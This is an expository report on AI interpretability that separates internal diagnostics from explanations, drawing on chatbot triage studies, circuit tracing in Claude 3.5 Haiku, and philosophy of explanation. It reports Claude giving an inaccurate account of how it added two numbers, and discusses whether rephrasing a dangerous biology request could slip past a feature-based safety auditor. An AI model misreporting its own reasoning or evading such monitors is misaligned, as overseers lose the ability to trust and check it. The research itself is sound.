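# Diagnostics and explanations: why knowing what a model computes differs from knowing why it is right or wrong

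## What is someone asking when they ask why a model gave an answer?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot turns an input into an output through a very large number of arithmetic operations. Researchers with access to the model can record the intermediate numbers and change some of them to see how the output changes. A diagnostic is a finding they make this way about the model's internal states, or about the part those states played in producing an output. An explanation answers a particular person's why-question about a model or its output. People mean several different things when they ask "why?" Some want to know what happened inside the model, and for them a diagnostic can be an explanation.

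In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people, among other things, on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service on 60 invented cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. One case concerns a 36-year-old man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The study's physicians graded this an emergency. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of the 16 variants, and in 13 of 16 when the message also gave measurements such as blood oxygen. Its replies mentioned a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted it because the man could still speak in full sentences.

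Suppose a real patient receives that reply, and that the patient, a doctor and a developer at the company all read it and ask "why?". They are probably asking four things between them:

1. The question of cause: what in the model and its input produced this output? The developer asks this about the one reply.
2. The question of truth: what makes this output correct or incorrect? The doctor thinks the advice is wrong and wants to say what is wrong with it.
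3. The question of belief: what reason is there to accept this output? The patient has to decide whether to stay at home.
4. The question of reliability: why does the model tend to be right, or wrong, on cases like this? The developer asks this too, on seeing the same mistake again and again with asthma.

These four questions are not a complete list. Zhong (2026) proposes *GFGE*, a framework for generating explanations, and points out that a rejected loan applicant also wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. But the four are enough to show how answering one question can leave the others unanswered.

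### What a trained model is, and an answer to the question of cause

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes the standard case for philosophers. Developers start with examples that each pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. A training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to shrink the gap between the function's outputs and the right ones. The developers then test the model on examples they held back, and a model that does well on these is said to generalize. Nobody has written down a rule for telling cats from dogs, so the model has only its parameters. With a chatbot, the examples are mostly text, the right output is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and further training turns the result into an assistant.

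A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its internal units take while processing an input, change with each new message. There are far too many of either for a person to read. ResNet, an image classifier that is small by present standards, has about 50 million parameters and uses some ten billion operations to classify a single picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). *Explaining Explanations*, the paper that gives these figures, points out that a list of every operation and parameter would be a complete account of such a network, but a person could do very little with it. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they can match to a concept such as "medical content".

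Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, did this with versions of the ChatGPT Health cases. They used three smaller models whose parameters are public, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model received the same patient's story twice, once with instructions to answer with one of four letters and once free to answer in prose. The medical features the team had picked out were active on the story in both formats, but inactive at the last token before the model produced its letter. A simple classifier could tell emergencies from other cases using the activations on the story, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The same information was weaker at the letter itself. The team also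 calculated how much each feature contributed directly to the choice of letter in the Gemma models. Features that peaked on the multiple-choice instructions made up over 91% of the total, ignoring sign, and the medical features contributed nothing.

This is a good example of a diagnostic, and it partly answers the question of cause. The strongest signs of the format's effect appear where the model selects an answer, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that clinical information they did not measure may also differ between formats. But the diagnostic does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The medical features were inactive at the letter in both Gemma models, yet the smaller model scored about 17 percentage points worse with letters than with prose, and the larger one scored 10 points better.

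### Answers to the other three questions

If "see a doctor in a day or two" is the wrong advice for the man with asthma, it is wrong because of the state of his lungs, what may happen to him overnight, and some view about how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a physician to audit a sample of model answers without seeing the automated graders' scores, and the physician did not agree with the emergency label for the asthma cases. The audit hardly overturns the label, since it involved one physician and a small sample, while three physicians had set the original labels from published guidelines. But it shows that physicians can disagree on medical grounds about the standard of correctness itself, meaning whatever determines which outputs count as right.

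The question of reliability concerns a pattern across many cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that 33 of 64 replies to emergency cases recommended too little urgency, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. None of the 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis contained this error. They suggest that the chatbot recognizes classic presentations but fails where the urgency depends on how an illness will develop, and that its training data may contain few clinical extremes. This explanation addresses the pattern, though they did not test the part about training data.

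Part of the pattern may also come from the test, so anyone explaining why models fail on half of emergencies should first check that they do. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same four emergency vignettes, without the 16 variants, through six leading models, not including ChatGPT Health. The share of answers with too little urgency was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the case was in a patient's words and the model could answer in prose, and 21% when the patient's words stayed the same but the model had to answer with a letter. All the prose answers counted as too little urgency advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders had to file under "within 24 to 48 hours" because there was no better category.

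The patient needs much less than any of this. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 50 high-risk respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026 and found too little urgency in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. A patient with frightening symptoms who knows these figures has a reason to doubt a chatbot's reassurance, even without knowing anything about activations or learning anything new about the lungs. The developer cannot learn from them why the errors happen. Similarly, if a lung specialist reads the reply and agrees with it, the patient has a fairly good reason to accept the advice, but the specialist's agreement does not explain why the model gave it.

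### Hempel's two kinds of why-question

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. Some are requests for an explanation. Someone who asks "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits?" takes it for granted that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. Others, which Hempel called epistemic, are requests for reasons to believe a statement, and they do not presuppose that the statement is true. If somebody says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, or that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music, a listener who asks why that should be so wants evidence or grounds. Hempel thought "Why should it be the case that *p*?" was misleading wording for an epistemic question, and preferred "Why should it be believed that *p*?"

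Hempel also held that the two kinds are connected. On his view, any adequate explanation of an event must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability, so an adequate explanation of *p* always supplies potential grounds for believing *p* as well. But grounds for believing *p* need not explain it. Experiments may give excellent evidence that a certain chemical inhibits the growth of cancer cells without explaining why it does, because, for Hempel, such evidence lacks the general laws or principles that an explanation needs.

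Salmon (1978) rejects the connection in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, arguing that one can explain an event without having had good grounds to expect it. He considers soldiers who watched an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957, a few of whom later developed leukaemia. Exposure to the radiation explains a soldier's illness because it raised the probability of leukaemia well above the ordinary level. But the probability was still far below one in a hundred, so the exposure would have been a poor reason to predict that any given soldier would fall ill. Salmon still agrees that the questions should be kept apart. He remarks that many why-questions, perhaps most, ask for justification or consolation, and that failing to distinguish these from requests for scientific explanation leads to endless confusion.

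To apply Hempel's distinction to the chatbot, we have to say which statement *p* stands for, and there is more than one candidate. Someone asking the question of cause wants an explanation of "The model told the patient to wait", which nobody doubts, since the reply is on the screen. The question of belief is the epistemic question about a different statement, "The patient can safely wait". Someone asking the question of truth takes that second statement to be true, or in the doctor's case false, and wants to know what makes it so. Someone asking the question of reliability wants an explanation of a generalization, for instance that the model tends to recommend too little urgency in asthma.

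Hempel's principle connects an explanation of why *p* is true with grounds for believing that same *p*. A good explanation of why the model told the patient to wait is also a good ground for believing that it told the patient to wait. The principle does not cover whether that explanation could also be a ground for believing that the patient can wait.

### Debugging, diagnostics and some unsettled words

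Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) draw a related contrast between debugging and explanation in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a classifier's output. They argue that when the classifier mislabels an object, the map is not much help to a lay user who wants to understand the mistake, though it may well help a researcher who is still designing the system. In the case they cite, researchers used what they had learned to add a correction step based on a store of general knowledge about objects. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore count saliency maps as debugging techniques, and reserve "explanation" for accounts that draw on the user's understanding of the subject matter.

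In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers design methods to meet narrow technical objectives and then advertise them for broad purposes such as "trust". They propose treating each method as a potential diagnostic, comparable to an X-ray or a heart-rate monitor. Neither gives a doctor a full picture of a person's health, but an X-ray is useful for finding a broken bone. The paper describes three steps for connecting a method to a "target use case": define the problem with the people who have it, select candidate methods, and test whether those methods solve the problem.

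Chen and colleagues use the running example of a data scientist whose model detects objects in photographs. "Debug the model" is too vague a goal to test a method against. Further discussion reveals that the data scientist suspects the model reports a tennis racket whenever there is a person in the picture. That suspicion is specific enough that one can check whether a given method reveals the problem. One should also check whether something simpler would work as well. They cite a study in which the model's confidence score was roughly as helpful to people making decisions as dedicated interpretability methods were. They still call the output of these methods "explanations", so their proposal is about what the methods are useful for and does not depend on whether that word is right.

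The difference between interpretability and explainability would be hard to settle, because researchers use the words in conflicting ways. Zhong finds three incompatible positions in the literature: that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words are interchangeable. In the interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers used them interchangeably, while 10 of 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability in much the same way as those ten, but also includes factors such as whether the developers have released the code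 and whether anyone could retrain the model. Räz treats explainable AI as part of interpretability, without further discussion.

This report uses "interpretability" to mean research into how models work inside, and uses "explainability" only where a source does. Most of the diagnostics below come from mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this work from studies of what a model outputs and of which parts of the input mattered. "Diagnostic" is therefore narrower here than it is for Chen and colleagues, who apply it to any tool that gives some insight into a model. An "explanation" still has to answer a person's question. The finding that medical features are inactive when a model picks its letter is a diagnostic regardless of who reads it. It is also at least part of an explanation for a developer who asked what produced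 the letter.

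## What do tools that look inside a model show?

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called activations, *h*, and each layer adds something to those numbers. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small, the list has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The tokens with the highest scores are the most probable continuations.

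In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort the methods of mechanistic interpretability by whether they only observe a model's internal states or also change them. Observation can show that a model contains some information. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing an internal state. Showing that the model uses it in one particular way takes much more work.

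### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish emergencies from other medical cases. They run the model on many cases that they have already labelled, record *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fit this formula to the labels:

probability = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero becomes 0.5. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*, not the model. The researchers then test the probe on cases they held back. Researchers have also trained probes on labels that aren't medical, including grammatical categories, sentence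 length, and whether the model's answer will be wrong.

If the probe does well on the new cases, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers and point out that detecting information does not explain how the model uses it. The model may not use it at all. Researchers fit the probe's weights, and nothing in the procedure checks whether later layers respond to the same combination of activations. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, for instance, urgency was easy to read from the activations, but the medical features contributed nothing directly to the choice of letter.

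### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for. Researchers can examine a model's neurons, its individual internal units, without choosing a concept in advance, but a single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them.

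A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that researchers train to untangle this mixture. It has the form

SAE(*h*) = *D*·φ(*E*·*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ ≈ *h*

The matrix *E* expands *h* into a longer list of numbers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines a GPT-2 autoencoder that expands 768 activations into 24,576 numbers. The function φ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the matrix *D* approximately reconstructs *h* from the rest. Training favours a close reconstruction and penalizes having many non-zero numbers at once. Each position in the long list is a feature with its own fixed pattern in *D*, so the autoencoder describes *h* as the sum of a few patterns. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a short description, such as "mold growth and health implications".

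Like a probe, an autoencoder gives evidence that information is present in a model. The label given to a feature is a hypothesis about what that information is, and nobody has yet tested it against the model's behaviour.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by copying that state from one run into another and seeing what happens to the output. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but finding it requires first identifying the main character, Simba.

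Yavuz first asked the model who the main character is and stored its activations at the last token of the question. Yavuz then asked the full question and measured the margin, which is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Finally, Yavuz ran the full question again, overwriting 12 selected neurons with their stored values, and measured the margin a second time. If the margin becomes negative, the model now prefers "Simba". On a set of such two-step questions, overwriting the selected neurons reversed the preference in 10 of 11 cases for the Qwen model, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Overwriting 12 random neurons never reversed it.

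This shows that the output depends on those neurons, but the dependence may have little to do with the subject of the question. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet giving the same 12 neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. Zeroing them had removed a roughly constant signal that the model needs for any of these answers, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris in particular. Even in the *Lion King* experiment, values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect came from general disruption. The conclusions a patching experiment can support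 therefore depend heavily on what the researcher puts in place of the original state.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests whether a state matters, but doesn't show how it combines with other states. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out a piece of computation. An attribution graph is a way to trace a circuit for a single prompt and output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they build these graphs at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

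The team first trains a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers rather than its own input. MLP layers transform the activations at each token, while attention layers move information between tokens. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" built out of features, many of which people can label. For the prompt under study, the team adds terms that correct the transcoder's errors and copies the attention patterns from the original run, so that the final outputs match the original model's exactly.

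With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The graph shows features as points and influences as arrows. The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences that reach it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

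The finished graph is a claim about what information the model uses and how. But the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different steps, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. The graph also does not explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

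In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95.

The graph contained parallel pathways. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. Another handled only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed what the team calls a lookup-table feature. This feature is active when the model adds two such numbers, and it activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. A more detailed diagram by Ameisen and colleagues also includes a path of intermediate precision.

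Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the network needs the lookup step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature received the two numbers directly and was active whenever they summed to 5. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 would both be positive. Its totals for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same amount, because the same four numbers go in, so at least one of them must also be positive. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step, and the network needs an intermediate step.

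To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for a final 6 shut down the whole last-digit pathway but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for a final 9 would give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead, and the team warns against reading much into such patterns. The tests support separate paths for size and the last digit better than they support any rule about which wrong digit will appear.

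Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A graph for this conversation showed the same features contributing to the answer as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such help.

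The answer 95 is correct because the tens in 36 and 59 add up to 80, the ones add up to 15, and 80 + 15 = 95. This doesn't depend on the model's pathways or its reply, and would still be true if the model had answered 96.

The pathways explain, at least partly, what caused the model to answer 95. The arithmetic explains why 95 is correct, and anyone who works through it has an excellent reason to believe the answer. The model's reply appears to be false as an account of what caused its answer. But its steps are valid arithmetic, so it correctly explains why 95 is the sum and gives a reader who checks them good grounds for believing that it is.

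Explaining the model's reliability requires both the pathways and the arithmetic. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so a correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than five determine the sum. If the model generally gets both, that would explain why it tends to be right about sums of this kind. A graph for one sum does not show how often the model gets both.

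### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether different circuits could pass all the same standard tests. They used networks small enough to check every alternative. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

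Researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination from a network that computes XOR, and found 85 different circuits that still computed it perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. The researchers also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each algorithm's intermediate values might be. To pass their causal test, replacing a value in the network had to change the output exactly as replacing it in the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, in 159 placements altogether.

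These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two accounts, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. But two different algorithms are enough to make the point. The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. All of these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they add that someone would have to show why.

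Yavuz examined this issue in real language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the Qwen model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

This problem is milder than the one with XOR. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any few with enough combined effect can change the model's answer, and all 12 could still be part of a single process. Such alternatives were much more common where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz noticed this pattern after seeing the data. The result is a reason not to call those 12 neurons *the* circuit, but it does not give two conflicting accounts of how the model arrives at Scar.

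### Features in untrained networks

A network with random parameters has learned no concepts for an autoencoder to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random networks with the architecture of the Pythia language models, in a wide range of sizes. They applied standard quality measures, including how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations and how well an automatic system can describe its features in words. In many settings, the autoencoders scored about as well on the random networks as on trained ones.

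Part of the reason may be that text has plenty of structure before any model learns from it. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, and a feature that is active on a single word is easy to label. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a feature plays a part in what the model has learned to do, though the finding does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same measures on a random network for comparison, and measuring how abstract the features are.

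### What Ladner and Althoff tested and what they proved

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, from September 2026, contains both experiments and proofs, which support different conclusions.

Ladner and Althoff rephrased sentences and checked whether the same features stayed active, in autoencoders and transcoders for five families of small open models. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after rephrasing by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which corresponds to eight or nine shared features out of 20. The transcoder for the same model did best, at 0.70. When another language model rewrote the sentence completely, the autoencoder's overlap was 0.05, or about two shared features. Some of this instability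 comes from the language model itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements.

The proofs bound how far an autoencoder or transcoder can depart from what it stands in for. They cover a box-shaped region around the activations for a sentence, large enough to include the activations of its variants. For an autoencoder, they bound the gap between *h* and SAE(*h*) in any single number, anywhere in the region. Because the region contains infinitely many points, the verification procedure passes all of it through the calculation at once. It always rounds outward, so the true gap can never exceed the bound it returns. Ladner and Althoff proved that this holds, and the proof assistant Lean checked the steps they had added to an existing verifier.

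A certified upper bound can be loose, so a large one does not prove that the gap is large. The researchers therefore also searched directly for points where the gap is large, which gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with verification built into the training cut the certified gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region, though the others may stay too.

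Ladner and Althoff's leading example is a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features had biological labels, which might alert a safety auditor. They changed "someone" to "somebody", searched the region of activations that such substitutions define, and found a point where all four features had dropped out of the top eight. But that point may not be the activation of any sentence a person could type. The example is a good reason not to base a safety decision on feature labels alone, but it is weaker evidence that a one-word change would get a dangerous request past an auditor. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time and do not yet extend to a whole model, or to transcoders whose features feed into many layers, like the one used in the addition study.

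### The case for trusting the results anyway

Anthropic's researchers report many of the weaknesses themselves. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of varied prompts. When they altered a feature in both models for a given prompt, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

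The researchers defend the graph by testing its main steps on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph included an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a different prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels before measuring the effects. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because a label that only sounded right would give no reason to expect "Sacramento". It also partly addresses the worry about untrained networks, which have no knowledge of state capitals to redirect.

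Replicating a result with different methods helps because the methods have different flaws. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons in language models, had also found that addition works through parallel rules about size and remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers, and found components for a number's magnitude and for its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Three approaches are unlikely to produce the same split between size and remainders purely as a by-product of their tools.

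A finding should also hold for inputs that played no part in its discovery. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the model gave the year. Volume 36 falls in 1995 if one counts volumes from 1959, so the model had to add even though the text contained no explicit addition problem. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998, as the addition study would predict. Yavuz's groups of neurons passed a similar test. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the groups kept almost the same order of strength, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, while the same neurons had little effect on other two-step questions.

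Even so, more than one account may fit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who wants an account for prediction or control, noting that physicists get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities. That is reasonable for a developer who needs to know what a particular change to the model will do, for instance when repairing an error. But it does not help a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the model is running, since both XOR algorithms passed the same causal test with perfect scores.

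## Why does the same finding answer one person's question and not another's?

A developer and a researcher can both ask why a model answered "Scar", read the same patching result, and disagree about whether it explains the answer. They want different sorts of reason and have different alternatives in mind. Hempel's distinction does not capture this difference, since neither is asking for grounds to believe anything. In 1980 the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed a theory that makes the sort of reason and the alternatives part of the question.

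### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can express many different questions, and the context has to settle which one a person is asking. It does so by fixing three things:

1. The topic is the statement the asker wants a reason for, such as "This conductor is warped". The asker takes it to be true.
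2. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. An engineer may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape.
3. The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. The engineer may want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible (a magnetic field, say), or the function that a warped conductor serves in the power station.

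The answer to a why-question can depend on the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the person is asking for. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body may want to know what moves it (the heart pumps it) or what its circulation does (it brings oxygen to the tissues). Both answers are correct, but giving one won't satisfy someone who wanted the other.

Van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form

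P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A.

For this to be true, P and A must be true, the other members of X must be false, and A must bear the relation R to P and X. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A bears this relation. He imagines being asked why he got up at seven. If the question is about the events that led to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If it is about his motive, he would mention the clatter without a "because", since a noise is not a motive.

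Some why-questions need to be corrected rather than answered because they assume something false. For example, if two conductors both warped, nobody can explain why only one of them did.

Meeting these conditions makes A an answer, though perhaps a poor one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, van Fraassen considers an answer good if it raises the probability of the topic relative to the alternatives and no rival answer "screens it off". An answer B screens off A if, once we know B, learning A doesn't change the topic's probability.

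### One loan and three contrasts

Suppose a bank decides on small loans with this model, in which all the numbers are invented:

score = 10 × income + 5 × years at address − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and missed payments are from the past two years. The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 300. Ana and Ben both apply.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 (320 points) | 32 (320 points) |
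| Years at address | 2 (10 points) | 6 (30 points) |
| Missed payments | 1 (−40 points) | 1 (−40 points) |
| Score | 290 | 310 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The formula and Ana's column give a true and complete account of how the model scored her. The model has no hidden layers, so further research into its workings could not add to that account.

When Ana asks why the bank refused her, she may mean why it refused the loan instead of approving it. The account answers this well. Her score was 10 points short of 300, which she would have reached with another €1,000 of income or two more years at her address. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 330.

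She may have heard about Ben and want to know why the bank refused her and approved him. Her missed payment doesn't answer that question, because Ben has one too, and neither does her income, because his is the same. They differ only in how long they have lived at their addresses, which gave Ben 20 more points. The formula is still enough to work this out, but only for someone who also has Ben's details.

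Or she may think the formula itself is wrong. Counting years at an address works against people who rent and have to move often, and a rule without that term would give her and Ben the same score, 280. She may then ask why the bank doesn't use the fairer rule. Suppose its developers tried both on 10,000 past loans, and the bank chose the rule with the address term because it made 610 wrong predictions while the other made 640. This explanation depends on the bank's records and what the bank cared about when it chose, neither of which is in the formula.

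The bank might also reply that Ana's question needs correcting because the other rule is not fairer, perhaps because it would shift refusals onto another group with an equally good claim. To settle that, Ana and the bank would have to agree on what fairness requires here, and the formula doesn't help with that either.

The example also exposes a difficulty in van Fraassen's way of comparing answers. "Your score was 290" screens off everything else about Ana, because once we know the score and the cutoff, her income and missed payment make no difference to the probability of a refusal. Yet she would learn very little from that answer. Van Fraassen could say that she wants a reason from among her own circumstances, so her relevance relation rules out the score. This is a fair reply, but it means that the relevance relation mostly determines which answer is better, and his critics have concentrated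 on that relation.

### What people expect when they ask why

Van Fraassen's theory is about the logic of questions, but there is also a good deal of evidence about how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, concentrating on "everyday" explanations of particular events and decisions. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

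Miller highlights four findings about everyday explanations. They are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without naming the alternative. They are selective, because people pick one or two causes from many, and hardly anyone expects the complete cause of an event. They are social, because the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe already. Finally, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalization leaves them dissatisfied unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalization itself.

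A bank clerk talking to Ana would probably mention only the missed payment, because it is the only thing that lowered her score and it looks like something that went wrong. But a slightly higher income would also have got her the loan. The clerk's choice depends on a sense of what is abnormal, and perhaps of who is responsible. Miller discusses both as influences on which causes people select for an explanation, and describes that selection as biased. An explanation can therefore be true, natural and welcome, and still mislead Ana about what she could do about her application.

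The finding about probabilities needs a qualification. "People who moved recently repay less often" is a weak explanation of Ana's refusal, for the reason Miller gives. But someone who asks the question of belief may need only a statistic, such as a chatbot's error rate. (Whether explanations of any kind lead people to better decisions is a separate matter, and one for experiments.)

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) define explanations as requiring an audience, unlike reasons and causes. A car may be red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because someone painted it, or because the dealer had no other colour. All of these are reasons, but which of them explains the colour depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. Likewise, "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for a loan refusal, but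 it gives the applicant no insight.

On their account, a reason is a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It need only be approximately true. This condition is convenient because many methods in explainable AI produce only approximations, but it is also risky because a person given an approximation may not know where it stops being a good one.

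Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) make this complaint in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Most of the methods they reviewed fit a simpler model to a complicated one and call the simpler model an explanation. They think the result is closer to what scientists call a model. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and an engineer who uses it should know this.

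Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and a method of this sort recovers the old formula as an approximation of the network for applicants like Ana. The approximation may correctly predict that another €1,000 would get her the loan, but be badly wrong about someone who earns three times as much. Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from Miller to show why such approximations fail. A person who learns that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. With three wings, the person would still think so, since a bee can lose a wing, but two wings might suggest a fly. Only eight legs and no wings would suggest a spider. No single weight for "number of wings" can capture this, because how much one wing matters depends on how many others are missing and on the number of legs.

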